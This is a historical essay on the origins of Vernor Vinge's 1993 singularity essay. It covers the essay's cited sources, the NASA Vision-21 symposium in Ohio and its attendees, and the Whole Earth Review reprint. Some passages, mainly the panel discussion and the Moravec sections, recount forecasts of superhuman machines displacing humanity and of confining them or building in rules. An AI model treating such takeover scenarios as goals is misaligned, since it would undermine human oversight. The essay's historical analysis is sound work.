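Vinge gives thin evidence that other people saw the "cataclysm" coming. He writes that recognition of it spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but he cites four works, and two are his own. The others are a Swedish novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, in which computers turn out to be the goal of evolution and humans a stage on the way, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983), about intelligent cells that remake the world very quickly. Bear was then living in the San Diego area and had studied at San Diego State, so his work is not very independent evidence.

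Science-fiction writers' difficulty with superhuman characters is odd evidence for a forecast, because such characters would be just as hard to write if nobody ever built a superhuman mind. But the difficulty suggests that Vinge did not get his idea only from trends in computer hardware, and it explains why he cared so much about unpredictability. In a passage added to a later edition, Vinge admitted that science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots.

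### Vinge's earlier versions

Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), which Campbell published, is about a chimpanzee with an amplified mind. It raises the question of what would happen if someone did the same to a person, but doesn't answer it. Vinge had come to the subject through intelligence amplification (IA), the route he still recommended in 1993.

"True Names" (1981) includes both routes. Its hackers hunt a mysterious figure who replies to messages only after long delays and turns out to be a program without enough computing power to think at human speed. To fight it, two of the hackers take over much of the world's network and briefly gain superhuman minds. In the essay, Vinge cites the novella only for the slow program, as an example of a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware.

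Accounts often say that Vinge first used the word "singularity" at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. But in his recollection, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he mentioned only "a scientific panel" and named no organiser or city. The most likely candidate is the national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which met in Pittsburgh that August. Pittsburgh would be a fitting place, since Hans Moravec worked there, but this is a guess based on the year and the subject.

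Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, credits the January 1983 column in Omni with the first use of the term in its present technological sense. Vinge said he had already used the term aloud, so the claim can be true only of print. The column also contains the argument about writers, in which Vinge wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, "so that the world remains intelligible".

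In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), characters jump forward in time inside fields where time stops, and come out to find that nearly everyone else has vanished. They argue about whether an enemy destroyed humanity or people became something greater, and Vinge never has to describe what happened. He left the novel off the essay's list.

### Counting the list

NASA's printed version and Vinge's university page list the same 30 sources. Thirteen are works of science or technology, nine are fiction, six are philosophy or general argument, and two are private communications. Several could fit in another category. Penrose and the biologist Gunther Stent were scientists, but Vinge uses their books for arguments about minds and the end of progress, so the books count here as philosophy or general argument. So do Freeman Dyson's published lectures, Vinge's Omni column, and a moral rule of Good's that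 Vinge remembered but could not trace. Ulam's tribute counts as science because a mathematical society published it.

Sorting by place is harder because Vinge names publishers but seldom says where the authors worked. The table lists each author by where they worked when the item appeared.

| Where the author worked | Science and technology | Philosophy and argument | Fiction | Private communication | Total |
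|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Kovacs | Searle, Stent, Vinge (1983) | Anderson, Bear, Herbert, Niven, Vinge (1981) | | 9 |
| Britain | Barrow and Tipler, Cairns-Smith, Good (1965) | Good's rule, Penrose | Stapledon | | 6 |
| Massachusetts | Margulis and Sagan, Minsky, Sims | | | Thearling | 4 |
| Los Alamos | Rasmussen, Ulam | | | | 2 |
| Princeton | Dyson (1979) | Dyson (1988) | | | 2 |
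| Pennsylvania | Moravec | | Swanwick | | 2 |
| Michigan | Conrad | | Vinge (1966) | | 2 |
| Sweden | | | Alfvén | | 1 |
| Unsettled | Drexler | | | Platt | 2 |

Eric Drexler is the hardest to place. He had studied at MIT and was associated with its AI laboratory when he wrote *Engines of Creation*, but moved to California around the time it came out. By April 1992 the programme of the Microcomputer Workshop listed him under the Foresight Institute, which he had helped found in Palo Alto. Charles Platt was a British-born writer living in the United States, and his private communication has no place of publication. John Barrow worked in Sussex but his co-author Frank Tipler was in New Orleans, so their book is only half British. Alfvén moved to the University of California, San Diego, in 1967, the year after his novel appeared in Swedish, and Vinge was a graduate student there at the time.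 Los Alamos also has a Californian connection, since Ulam wrote to Oppenheimer on University of California paper and the university ran the laboratory for the government, but the laboratory is in New Mexico.

California therefore has nine of the 30 items, more than anywhere else, or eleven if both unsettled items are counted there. Without Vinge's three pieces, it has seven of 27. None of the published items came from a Californian publisher, but this means little because most American trade publishers and science-fiction magazines were in New York.

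The list also has gaps. FoAM, an arts organisation that began in Brussels, keeps a copy of the essay that lists 32 sources. One addition is Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), the source of the robot laws that Vinge had discussed without a reference. Vinge may have left out other sources too, so the proportions matter more than the exact numbers.

### What the Californians supplied

Five of the nine works of fiction Vinge cites come from California, but only one of the thirteen works of science does, or two if Drexler's is counted. The certain one is a paper by Gregory Kovacs and colleagues at Stanford on electrodes that connect to regrowing nerves, which Vinge cites when discussing prosthetic limbs. Moravec earned his doctorate at Stanford but was in Pittsburgh when he wrote his book on hardware trends.

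The two Berkeley professors are on the list largely as opponents. John Searle argued against machine minds. Stent predicted that progress would end, though Vinge points out that Stent had said transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

Frank Herbert worked for a San Francisco newspaper while he was writing *Dune*, which Vinge cites for its ban on thinking machines, a kind of law he thought would fail. He cites Poul Anderson, who lived near Berkeley, for an early depiction of a link between brain and computer, and Larry Niven, in Los Angeles, for a horrible picture of an immortal mind repeating itself. These are useful illustrations, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The only Californians Vinge cites for the runaway growth of intelligence are Bear and himself.

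The list alone can't show how much Vinge took from the company of Californian writers and how much from reading magazines. A defender of the Californian origin claim could argue that Vinge learned to think about the subject through fiction, and that half a dozen writers in one state suggest a local community. The argument has some weight, since science-fiction writers do meet and read one another. But Anderson and Herbert first published these stories in New York magazines, which Vinge could have read before he moved to California. Niven's story also appeared in a New York magazine, in 1967, when Vinge was already in San Diego, but he could have bought that magazine anywhere.

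### Massachusetts and the 1992 workshop

The Massachusetts group is smaller than the Californian one but closer to AI research. Vinge borrowed the idea that a mind is a society of simpler parts from Marvin Minsky of MIT, and used it to imagine what a strongly superhuman mind might contain. Hillis, a student of Minsky's, co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 and did not leave for California until 1996. Two more of Vinge's sources, Karl Sims and Kurt Thearling, worked for that company. Three of the four Massachusetts items therefore come from one circle and are not independent of each other.

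Thearling told Vinge about "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", a workshop the company held on 24–26 August 1992. The workshop's range of hardware estimates became the essay's main evidence of what researchers expected. Vinge cites only a personal communication for it and does not say whether he attended. He joked that the title gave away the participants' views. A workshop with that title was unlikely to attract many sceptics, so the participants' agreement that minds could exist outside biology shows what one group of enthusiasts believed.

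Many of the scientific sources had American military funding. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, Minsky credits the Office of Naval Research with funding his theory since the early 1970s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, bought so many of Thinking Machines' computers that rivals complained of a subsidy, and it cut its purchases in 1991, according to *Thinking Machines Corporation*, an archived history. Los Alamos designed nuclear weapons, and someone at a defence institute typed Good's paper. These military ties connect more of the scientific sources than the counterculture does, but they overlap with a Californian origin, because Stanford and Berkeley took defence money too.

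Vinge thanks two people by name, Carroll of San Diego State and Davidson of Sun Microsystems. Both were in California, but he credits them only with discussing a draft. He also asked for help finding Good's missing rule, and people on "the net" pointed him to articles by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", a proposed code for dealing with extraterrestrials. Neither was the source he remembered, and those people could have been anywhere.

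## The NASA symposium in Ohio

Vinge wrote his essay for a meeting of aerospace engineers. Vision-21, a volunteer group of scientists and engineers from the NASA Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, organised the symposium. The laboratory, which NASA has since renamed for the astronaut John Glenn, worked on jet engines, rockets and spacecraft power. The group held the symposium because its members thought laboratories like their own had become too cautious, a concern that had little to do with artificial intelligence.

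### Why the engineers wanted speculation

Marc Millis, a member of the group, explained its thinking at the start of NASA's proceedings. He borrowed an S-shaped curve from a 1986 business book by Richard Foster. Early work on a technology achieves little, a breakthrough brings rapid gains, and then physical limits make each further improvement small. Going further requires a different technology with its own curve, as when steamships overtook sailing ships. Millis thought established institutions were bad at switching because all their expertise lay in the old technology.

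He also drew the path from idea to product as a staircase rising from conjecture to science, then to technology and commerce. Vinge's essay belongs on the bottom step, conjecture, because it reports no experiment and describes machines that nobody knew how to build. At the group's smaller meetings in the laboratory, listeners used a worksheet to list what was positive about an idea, then what was interesting, and finally what was negative. This order is sensible for collecting ideas but poor for testing them. Millis admitted that the group could not yet claim any breakthroughs.

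Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, was a physicist at Sverdrup Technology, a contractor to the laboratory. He also wrote science fiction, and one of his short stories had won a Hugo in 1992. In his introduction he complained that researchers now had to get something to market within three years or face cancellation. "Visionaries are an endangered species," he wrote. The volume opens with a short poem, initialled GL, about robots that explore the universe ahead of us.

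Landis very probably knew Vinge's fiction, though it isn't clear who suggested inviting him. The organisers wanted speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. Moravec qualified for his work in robotics and his proposals for using long tethers to move things in orbit, and Vinge for his science and his fiction.

### From asteroids to cyberspace

The group had held one symposium before, on 3 and 4 April 1990, under the title "Space Travel for the Next Millennium". Sercel (1990), in *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids*, speculated about human activity in space in the later twenty-first century. Haloulakos and Boehmer (1990) discussed nuclear rocket stages for missions to Mars and outlined some far-future propulsion schemes. Both papers came from southern California, Sercel's from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena and the other from McDonnell Douglas in Huntington Beach.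 Two papers are a small sample, but they show that California's aerospace industry, a different community from the counterculture in Sausalito, also speculated about the far future.

Computing became the theme of the second meeting. In November 1992 a Lewis employee posted *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* (Schilling, 1992) to Internet discussion groups on graphics and robotics. The notice invited papers that might seem "unconventional or visionary". The organisers wanted to apply cyberspace and virtual reality to space propulsion, power and communication. They also planned a project for Cleveland schools with a lunar rover robot. The notice listed Vinge as a speaker and identified him by two works of fiction, *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*. NASA must therefore have asked him by 11 November, more than four months before he spoke.

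A second notice, Chen (1992), in *CONF*, went to a virtual-reality discussion group on 31 December. By then Myron Krueger, an inventor of virtual-reality systems, had joined the programme, and Richard Voss, an IBM researcher who worked on fractals, had dropped out. Registration cost $120, or $175 after mid-February. Neither notice mentions artificial intelligence or superhuman minds, apart from the title of Moravec's book *Mind Children*. People who signed up after reading these notices were expecting to hear about cyberspace and spacecraft, and few can have expected a forecast that the human era would end.

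According to the foreword, the meeting took place at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, a suburb west of Cleveland. The laboratory's Aerospace Technology Directorate sponsored it with the Ohio Aerospace Institute, a nearby nonprofit research and education body. NASA's catalogue wrongly gives the location as the laboratory, which makes a hotel conference with an entrance fee seem more official than it was. The error started on a form at the back of the proceedings, and the Energy Department's catalogue repeats it along with NASA's abstract. The 1990 meeting was held at the laboratory, which may explain the confusion.

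### The papers around Vinge's

Moravec's paper, "The Universal Robot", is the closest to Vinge's in subject, but its timetable is slower. Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work and concluded that matching it would take about a billion calculations per second, which he scaled up to ten trillion for the whole brain. He expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, with the brain power of a reptile "and the personality of a washing machine". Later generations would learn from experience in the 2010s, rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s and reason like people in the 2030s. He did not expect robots that could replace humans in every essential task until after 2050.

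Vinge expected the singularity by 2030, when Moravec thought robots would only be starting to reason. The two men differed mainly over what was needed besides faster chips. Moravec thought machines would have to acquire sight and movement in stages, roughly as animals had, because those abilities were much harder to program than chess or algebra. Vinge also saw routes to the singularity through networks and enhanced people, which could start with minds that already had those abilities.

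Moravec also led a workshop called "Pigs in Cyberspace", in which he imagined robots spreading through space until they ran out of room and then packing more and more computation into the matter they already had. He estimated a human brain at 10¹⁵ bits, and a whole person with a simulated body and surroundings at 10¹⁸. A city of a million such people would need 10²⁴ bits. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, so at 100 atoms per bit it could hold 10⁵⁴ bits, or 10³⁰ cities.

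Moravec thought human minds would do badly in this cyberspace. A person who entered it with a simulated body would be like someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would give up the simulated body, then replace their innermost mental processes with better programs, until they were no longer human. He added that minds this powerful could replay all of human history many times just by thinking about the past, and concluded that the present moment is "almost certainly" one of these replays.

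The audience argued with Moravec. Millis, who took notes, recorded people asking whether practically immortal minds would keep any instinct to compete or survive. Others asked whether a vast collective mind would turn into a bureaucracy, or whether machines that could give themselves pleasure at will would lose interest in everything else. These were good objections to Vinge as well as Moravec, since both assumed that competition would continue. Millis also used Vinge's phrase "Technological Singularity" for the point at which machines become more intelligent than their makers, and credited it to Vinge's talk of 30 March. The workshop was on the 31st, so at least one engineer had picked up the term within a day.

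Two of the other invited speakers worked on projects closer to intelligence amplification (IA). Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center described a remotely operated submarine that her team had used in Antarctica in late 1992, beneath the three metres of permanent ice that cover Lake Hoare. The operator wore a headset that showed the view from the submarine's camera, which turned with the operator's head. A typical session lasted six hours, while a diver could stay down for less than one. Later, when the submarine was under the sea ice at McMurdo Sound, someone in California pointed its camera by satellite with a one-second delay. Stoker presented the method as an alternative to artificial intelligence for exploring Mars, because a person supplies the intelligence.

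Krueger, who ran a company in Connecticut, wanted computers that people could use without wearing special equipment. Cameras would follow a person around a room, and the person would give commands by pointing and talking. He thought people would resist goggles and gloves, and would accept a headset only when it looked like ordinary glasses. Vinge argued that work like Krueger's and Stoker's could lead to superhuman intelligence, which neither of them predicted in these papers.

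J. Storrs Hall of Rutgers University in New Jersey proposed a "Utility Fog" that would fill a room with robots a tenth of a millimetre across, each with twelve arms to grip its neighbours. About 16 million would fit into a cubic inch. The robots would take up only a tenth of the air, so people could still breathe. They could imitate a chair or cushion a fall by pushing and holding together. Hall expected each robot to contain a processor as powerful as a 1993 supercomputer.

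Hall also worried about control. He recalled the film *Forbidden Planet*, in which an ancient race builds a machine that obeys its thoughts and is destroyed when the machine acts on its hidden hatreds. He proposed requiring a fully conscious command for every action and giving each person sole control of the fog close to their body. Vinge's objection to built-in rules is weaker here because the fog was a tool with no aims of its own.

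Landis contributed a paper on why aliens have not visited Earth. He supposed that spacefarers can reach only nearby stars, and that each colony has some probability P of founding colonies itself. If P is below a critical value, expansion always stops after a finite number of colonies. If P is above it, colonies fill most of the galaxy but leave small gaps. Near the critical value, they leave very large empty regions, and Earth could be in one of these even if many civilisations exist. Vinge's essay has no such model, so readers can't work out how its conclusions would change if, say, progress were twice as hard.

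### The panel

Landis also moderated a discussion among Vinge, Moravec, Stoker and Krueger, choosing from written questions from the audience. It began with virtual reality. Vinge thought simulations could become good enough to satisfy people who wanted to retreat into them, but he called confusing simulation with reality "one of the most deadly mistakes a person can make".

Landis then asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people. Moravec said they would compete with each other. Vinge remarked that Moravec had not said they would compete with people. "No, we are out of the game," Moravec answered. He expected companies to automate every job from the factory floor to the president's office, and their taxes to support a retired human race. At first the companies would compete for people's money, but later they would compete mostly for territory and materials in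 space, and dealings with humans would become a tiny part of their business.

Krueger asked what would force them to compete, since computers had no drive to reproduce. He suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless people programmed them otherwise. Moravec replied that evolution would work on the companies. Random variation would be enough to start the process, and whichever company expanded most would come to dominate. He conceded that in a closed market, where one firm's gain is another's loss, companies might do better by restraining competition. His prediction therefore depends on an open frontier, where one company has room to break away and grow.

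Vinge gave a simpler reason to expect competitive machines. He thought the first successful robots would probably come from people who had a motive to make them competitive. This reason doesn't depend on millions of years of evolution or an empty solar system. It also traces the competitiveness to human decisions, which people could at least in principle make differently. Vinge then qualified the comparison with animals by noting that bacteria pass genes to one another, so a successful trait can spread without one family replacing the rest. Machines that shared their successes in this way might compete in a way that no animal does.

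Another question was how a designer could create something more intelligent than itself. Vinge suggested a weaker sense of the word "design". People who built the largest software systems already let their tools produce partial solutions, picked out the ones that worked and built on them, without fully understanding each step. A mind made this way would be a mystery to its makers, as children are to their parents. Krueger said that even a program that searched every obvious next step would do something people were bad at, because so many discoveries look obvious only afterwards.

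Moravec had seen a version of this in his own field. In the 1970s, programmers wrote robot-vision software by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. By 1993 the best programs had several thousand settings, and an outer program tried different values until performance stopped improving. He expected nearly all intelligent systems to learn most of their behaviour this way. Vinge wrote in the essay only that the software would be "a tricky process", so the panel gave a fuller account of where a superhuman mind might come from. That account was also a good forecast, since engineers now train AI systems by automatically adjusting billions of settings and only partly understand the results.

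The panel was less convincing on what would make a machine smarter. Moravec argued that a mind like ours that ran faster would be more intelligent, because it could solve bigger problems in the time available. Krueger agreed that intelligence tests mostly measure speed. Landis objected that relativity would still have been a great achievement if it had taken Einstein fifty years. Someone in the audience doubted that people could even recognise a higher intelligence, any more than a rose bush understands the deer eating it. Moravec thought they would notice when it beat them in business. Krueger said "We would kill it" when asked what people would do when they recognised one.

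Towards the end, Landis asked how to overcome the barriers to new technology. After a long exchange about research funding, Stoker returned to the question and asked where people wanted to go. If they were going to build machines within fifty years that would put them out of business, she said, "is that where we want to be?"

Krueger doubted that people would run out of things to do, and said the unhappiest people he had known were those with nothing they had to do. He also thought the work had its own momentum. He said there was a competition to reach the place Stoker did not want to go, "and if you don't get there first", before she interrupted and told him they were heading for a collision. Krueger replied that people had already conceded many things to animals and machines, such as strength to the ox and arithmetic to the calculator, without suffering much.

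Moravec was more cheerful. He thought human instincts suited small tribes better than crowded cities, and that robots could let people live somewhat like hunter-gatherers, off what the land produced. Stoker asked about a world where machines were better at everything and free time was endless. Moravec said the machines would "just become part of the landscape". Landis then asked each speaker to name a technology they wished for, and Vinge chose cheap transport to low Earth orbit.

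Nobody really answered Stoker. Krueger's examples don't help much, because people who lost to machines at arithmetic could still think better than them, and she was asking about machines that were better at thinking too. His remark about getting there first repeats the essay's claim that competition makes prevention impossible, but it doesn't address whether the race is worth winning. Vinge, whose paper had warned of extinction that same week, did not speak during this exchange, and no one on the panel mentioned the confinement or built-in rules his essay discussed.

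The exchange also fits badly with the idea that enthusiasm for superhuman machines was especially Californian. Stoker, who worked in Silicon Valley, raised the doubt, while Moravec from Pennsylvania and Krueger from Connecticut tried to reassure her. Moravec made the boldest predictions at the meeting, though four speakers can't represent their regions.

### Vinge's discussion session

Each invited speaker named in the foreword also held a smaller session. The programme for these sessions lists Vinge under the wrong university, the University of California in San Diego. Tim Sarver-Verhey of NASA Lewis took the notes, which are two paragraphs long.

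The first half was about art. Rob Fisher, a sculptor at Carnegie Mellon University, used computers to design very large hanging structures. At the symposium he presented a plan to put glowing figures, each about 80 feet high, on the roof of a Pittsburgh science museum. He described his work as an example of the partnership between people and machines that Vinge had recommended as a way to approach the Singularity. Vinge agreed and mentioned others doing similar work.

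Sarver-Verhey and a colleague, Peter Michaels, then discussed the Internet. They worried about a division between the general public and the universities, companies and government offices that increasingly depended on networks. Vinge and Michaels replied that public access was growing, citing the Cleveland Free-Net, a local computer service that anyone could use for free. The example also shows that Ohio had its own culture of public computer networks. The notes don't mention extinction or runaway intelligence. They are only two paragraphs long and can't cover the whole conversation, but they suggest that this audience found intelligence amplification (IA) easier to talk about than the end of the human era, perhaps because some of them were already using the tools.

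### Who came

The proceedings end with a list of attendees. Each entry is counted here as one person, under the state or country in the postal address, regardless of employer.

| Address | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 55 | 35 listed under NASA Lewis, 11 at its contractors, 9 others |
| California | 7 | Vinge, Stoker, two from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, two authors of contributed papers, one journal publisher |
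| Other US addresses | 11 | Including Moravec, Krueger, Hall and Fisher |
| Canada | 2 | Both from Thunder Bay, Ontario |
| Total | 75 | |

The organisers had advertised well beyond Ohio, on the Internet and through a publisher's mailing list of people interested in virtual reality, but almost three-quarters of those listed had Ohio addresses, and about three in five worked for the laboratory or its contractors.

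The real total was higher, because the alphabetical list starts at "Davidian". It omits Sheila Bailey, the general chairman, and John Dalton, the NASA manager who spoke at the banquet. Roughly a fifth of American surnames begin with A, B or C, which would put attendance above ninety. Even if all the missing people had come from California, Ohio would still have had about twice as many attendees as California.

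Only three of the seven Californians were from the San Francisco Bay Area: Stoker; G. David Nordley, a writer in Sunnyvale; and Ben Delaney of the *CyberEdge Journal*, which covered virtual reality from an office at 1 Gate Six Road, Sausalito. Whole Earth Review was nearby, at 27 Gate Five Road, but Stewart Brand wrote that he heard about the paper from Vinge himself, which suggests that Delaney was not the source.

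A defender of the Californian origin claim could fairly point out that two of the four keynote speakers, Vinge and Stoker, worked in California. The Cleveland engineers hosted the symposium and made up the audience, but they did not come up with the idea of the Singularity.

### How far this was government science

NASA's name makes the essay look more official than it was. NASA's Conference Publications collect papers from meetings that the agency sponsors, and including a paper does not make its conclusions NASA policy. The agency paid for some of the work, and the form at the back of the proceedings gives a project number and the contract under which Landis worked. But Vinge worked for a state university and acknowledges no NASA grant. NASA filed the volume under "Astronautics (General)", and the catalogue labels all of it a work of the US government, but Vinge put his own copyright notice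 on the paper and allowed anyone to copy it unchanged.

The papers seem to have had only light review. In the notice, Schilling asked contributors for a one-page abstract with enough detail "for an assessment of content" and promised to print selected papers, but did not mention referees. Vinge was an invited speaker, so he did not have to compete for a place. The only reviewers he mentions in the essay are his own "informal reviewers".

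Other parts of the volume suggest that the editors did not screen contributions strictly. Scott Galloway of Thunder Bay contributed a plan to colonise the Milky Way, financed by three new currencies. He recommended reverse-engineering UFOs and closed with lines credited to the rock band Hawkwind. In his workshop text, Moravec multiplied 10³⁰ cities per solar system by 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies, and got 10⁵¹ instead of 10⁵². These flaws don't weaken Vinge's argument, but they mean that its publication by NASA adds very little support for it.

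NASA published the volume in December 1993, the same month the Winter issue of Whole Earth Review seems to have come out. The case for the Ohio symposium as the first place to present the essay therefore depends on the talk in March.

There is no sign that NASA started a programme on superhuman intelligence as a result. The propulsion workshop ended with suggested next steps for rocket engineers, and a session on training recommended teaching instructors about virtual reality, but the notes of Vinge's session contain no recommendations. The closest successor was the Breakthrough Propulsion Physics project, which Millis ran for NASA from 1996 to 2002 to look for ways to move spacecraft without propellant.

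## The reprint in Whole Earth Review and what was cut

Vinge's other publisher, Whole Earth Review, was a small magazine that carried no advertising and had been losing money for years, but it is the essay's strongest link to the Californian counterculture. Whole Earth Redux (2026), a series of essays, describes Whole Earth as "the publication that defined California's counterculture", and the historian Fred Turner credits the people around it with carrying countercultural ideas into the computer industry. If the magazine had prompted Vinge's essay, or reshaped it for its readers, the claim of a Californian origin would be much stronger. Stewart Brand left an account of how the article came about, and the reprint is similar enough to the original to compare passage by passage.

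### From catalogue to magazine

Brand started the Whole Earth Catalog in 1968 to tell people where to find good do-it-yourself books, magazines and equipment. The spring edition of the Whole Earth Catalog (1970) said it would list items that were useful as tools, relevant to independent education, high in quality or low in cost, and easy to get by mail. Its statement of purpose began, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." It said that the gross defects of government, big business, formal education and the church now hid their benefits, and described the growth of "intimate, personal power" as a welcome alternative.

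The Catalog soon had a supplement that printed articles as well as reviews. One edition won a National Book Award in 1972, and a judge resigned because it was "not a book". Brand closed the business at the height of its success, then started a magazine, CoEvolution Quarterly, in 1974. It had become Whole Earth Review by the end of 1984. Brand told this history in his editorial for the summer 1993 issue, where he summed up the magazine's formula as "follow an editor's curiosity and don't get in the way of the writers". Kevin Kelly edited the magazine from 1984 to 1990, and Howard Rheingold succeeded him. A nonprofit, POINT, published it from Sausalito.

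Whole Earth Review's circulation was shrinking, according to figures it printed. The magazine reported newsstand circulation of 31,150 in its December 1989 issue and 16,500 in its winter 1992 issue, and the figure was 12,800 by the following September. Subscriptions hardly changed.

| Issue | Subscriptions | Newsstand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 65, December 1989 | 21,752 | 31,150 | 52,902 |
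| No. 77, Winter 1992 | 23,320 | 16,500 | 39,820 |
| No. 79, June 1993 | 22,586 | 12,888 | 35,474 |
| No. 80, September 1993 | 22,000 | 12,800 | 34,800 |

In the autumn 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, Rheingold wrote of about 25,000 subscribers and "about as many newsstand buyers". That is some 15,000 more people than the figures printed a few pages later, which are probably more reliable because they are more specific. If the winter issue sold about as well as the autumn one, the magazine distributed roughly 35,000 copies of Vinge's article, whereas probably fewer than a hundred people had attended the symposium in Ohio.

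That winter issue almost came out late because the magazine was changing printers. Its printer in Louisville, Kentucky, had refused to print an obscene cartoon about Woody Allen in the summer issue. Rheingold had the cartoon blacked out, with a notice telling readers why, and decided to leave the firm even though it charged $25,000 a year less than the next bidder. He warned readers that he might not find an affordable printer in time to distribute No. 81 on schedule. He was also trying to balance the budget for a new edition of the Catalog, which he hoped would bring the magazine more readers.

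### Enthusiasts and doubters

Whole Earth's editors liked to print enthusiasts and doubters together. The December 1984 issue of *Whole Earth Review* contained "Six Grave Doubts About Computers" by Jerry Mander, a critic of television. According to the article's summary, "a few paltry benefits" blind people into accepting computers. The issue also reviewed William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the novel that popularized the word "cyberspace."

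Several of the people and projects behind Vinge's argument had appeared in the magazine long before he did. The summer 1986 issue of Whole Earth Review advertised Marvin Minsky's "Society of Mind" on its cover, along with a piece by Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer and writer who disliked industrial technology. The spring 1987 cover line, "A Machine Who Thinks", referred to the Connection Machine, a computer made by Thinking Machines. Five years later, that company held the workshop from which Vinge took his range of hardware estimates.

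Whole Earth Review gave the subject its fullest treatment in its summer 1989 issue, which had a special section on whether the human body was obsolete. Hans Moravec contributed an article subtitled "Humans are evolving into robots". The forum that followed had seventeen contributors, including Minsky, Eric Drexler, the novelists William Burroughs and Kathy Acker, the feminist writer Susan Griffin, and Starhawk, a leader of the modern pagan movement. One sceptical writer quoted "If it ain't broke, don't fix it", and was happy to use a computer and a backpack but saw no reason to replace the body.

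In June 1990, Whole Earth Review gave nanotechnology similar treatment. Drexler and the writer Simson Garfinkel debated it in four parts, and the journalist Steven Levy reported on the first conference on the subject. The debate gave a named critic room to reply, which Vinge's article did not. Vinge responded to Drexler's ideas about confinement, but the issue carried no reply from Drexler.

The early 1990s issues have the same mixture. The spring 1992 issue of Whole Earth Review, whose staff described their readers as "a community of tool-users", included articles on forest activism and a witch's manifesto. Another issue from about this time ran an editorial urging readers with no interest in technology to read about the coming data network anyway. The editors clearly did not think they were writing only for computer enthusiasts.

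The editorial that opened the 1992 "Deep Evolution" issue of Whole Earth Review is perhaps the closest parallel to Vinge's warning. It called computational biology, which uses computers to imitate and direct evolution, a new "Faustian bargain" and compared it with the physics that led to nuclear weapons. It located the laboratories doing this work in New Mexico, Michigan and Massachusetts. Vinge's scientific sources include people from all three states, so the magazine was bringing much of this thinking into California from elsewhere.

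### Brand's invitation

Brand recalls in his introduction to Vinge's article that he wanted the piece for an issue he was guest-editing, but Vinge had just presented the paper in Ohio. Vinge revised it "in due course" and sent it in.

The issue Brand meant was No. 79, dated 12 June 1993. He was filling in as editor for Rheingold, who was finishing a book, and described the contents as what he had found "most interesting and available in the winter of 1992-93". Vinge spoke in Ohio at the end of March. If he replied to Brand soon afterwards, Brand had about ten weeks before the cover date and much less before the printer's deadline. The contents list for that issue of Whole Earth Review (1993) does not include Vinge. His article appeared two issues later, when Rheingold was editor again.

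Brand was writing some months after these events, and he may have asked Vinge earlier than his account implies. But to have prompted the paper, he would have had to approach Vinge before NASA did, and nothing in his account suggests that. NASA's notice of 11 November 1992 already named Vinge as a speaker, before the winter in which Brand gathered his material. Brand was too late to prompt the essay, though he deserves credit for the revision and for bringing it to the magazine's readers.

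The introduction must date from the autumn, because Brand mentions that *A Fire Upon the Deep* had won the 1993 Hugo, which was awarded in early September at the World Science Fiction Convention in San Francisco. The online transcription is dated 10 December, which fits the magazine's quarterly schedule, since the previous two issues were dated 12 June and 12 September.

If Vinge had met Brand's deadline, his article would have appeared in the summer issue, alongside more closely related pieces. That issue included Kelly's report on the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption, and reviews of Drexler's *Nanosystems* and the new magazine Wired. Kelly and the musician Brian Eno also listed "unthinkable" futures, possibilities that planners tend to dismiss. One of Kelly's was that computer power would stop doubling on schedule, so he evidently thought most planners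 took its growth for granted. Vinge described almost the same event as the most likely sign that there would be no Singularity.

Brand's interest in the singularity differed slightly from Vinge's. He wrote that accelerating technology was already "distorting human institutions and expectations", whether or not an event horizon lay ahead. He did not mention superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered essential. The magazine's readers therefore reached Vinge's argument after an introduction that used "singularity" in the looser sense of people struggling to keep up with change.

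### The winter issue

The issue of Whole Earth Review that printed the article sorted its contents into departments such as Community, Livelihood and Education. Vinge's article was listed first of three under Technology. The department also had reviews of a Pentel pencil, something called Slime, and two of Vinge's books, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Across Realtime*, which includes *Marooned in Realtime*. Both book reviews were on page 95, so the article took up eight pages at most.

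William H. Calvin's "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" began on the next page and was at most three pages long. Calvin was a neurobiologist at the University of Washington in Seattle, so the magazine had again chosen an expert from outside California. Vinge's article had lost its subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but Calvin's title still mentioned caution.

Calvin's research is closely related to Vinge's comparison of thinking with natural selection. According to Edge's profile *William H. Calvin*, he studies the "darwinian brain wiring" that lets a person improve a thought in a split second. On this view, a brain produces several versions of a thought and selects among them, so thinking is a very fast kind of evolution.

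That view helps Vinge's argument in one respect, because if the same process gained so much by moving from genes to neurons, it might gain again by moving to faster hardware. But it also shows that the analogy leaves out the need for some way to tell better versions from worse ones, without which selection doesn't improve anything. A machine that produced variations a million times faster but tested their quality poorly would mostly produce bad variations faster, which is much the same problem that Vinge's speeded-up dog has.

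Calvin returned to the subject ten months after the winter issue in *The Emergence of Intelligence* (1994), a Scientific American article on how human intelligence arose. He expanded it into the book *How Brains Think* (1996), whose last chapter considers superhuman intelligence. Calvin wrote there that people who create such a mind will be playing God, and he urged them to be considerate because civilisation is fragile. This is close to Vinge's advice to take care over the initial conditions, although Vinge doubted that anyone would know which ones were right.

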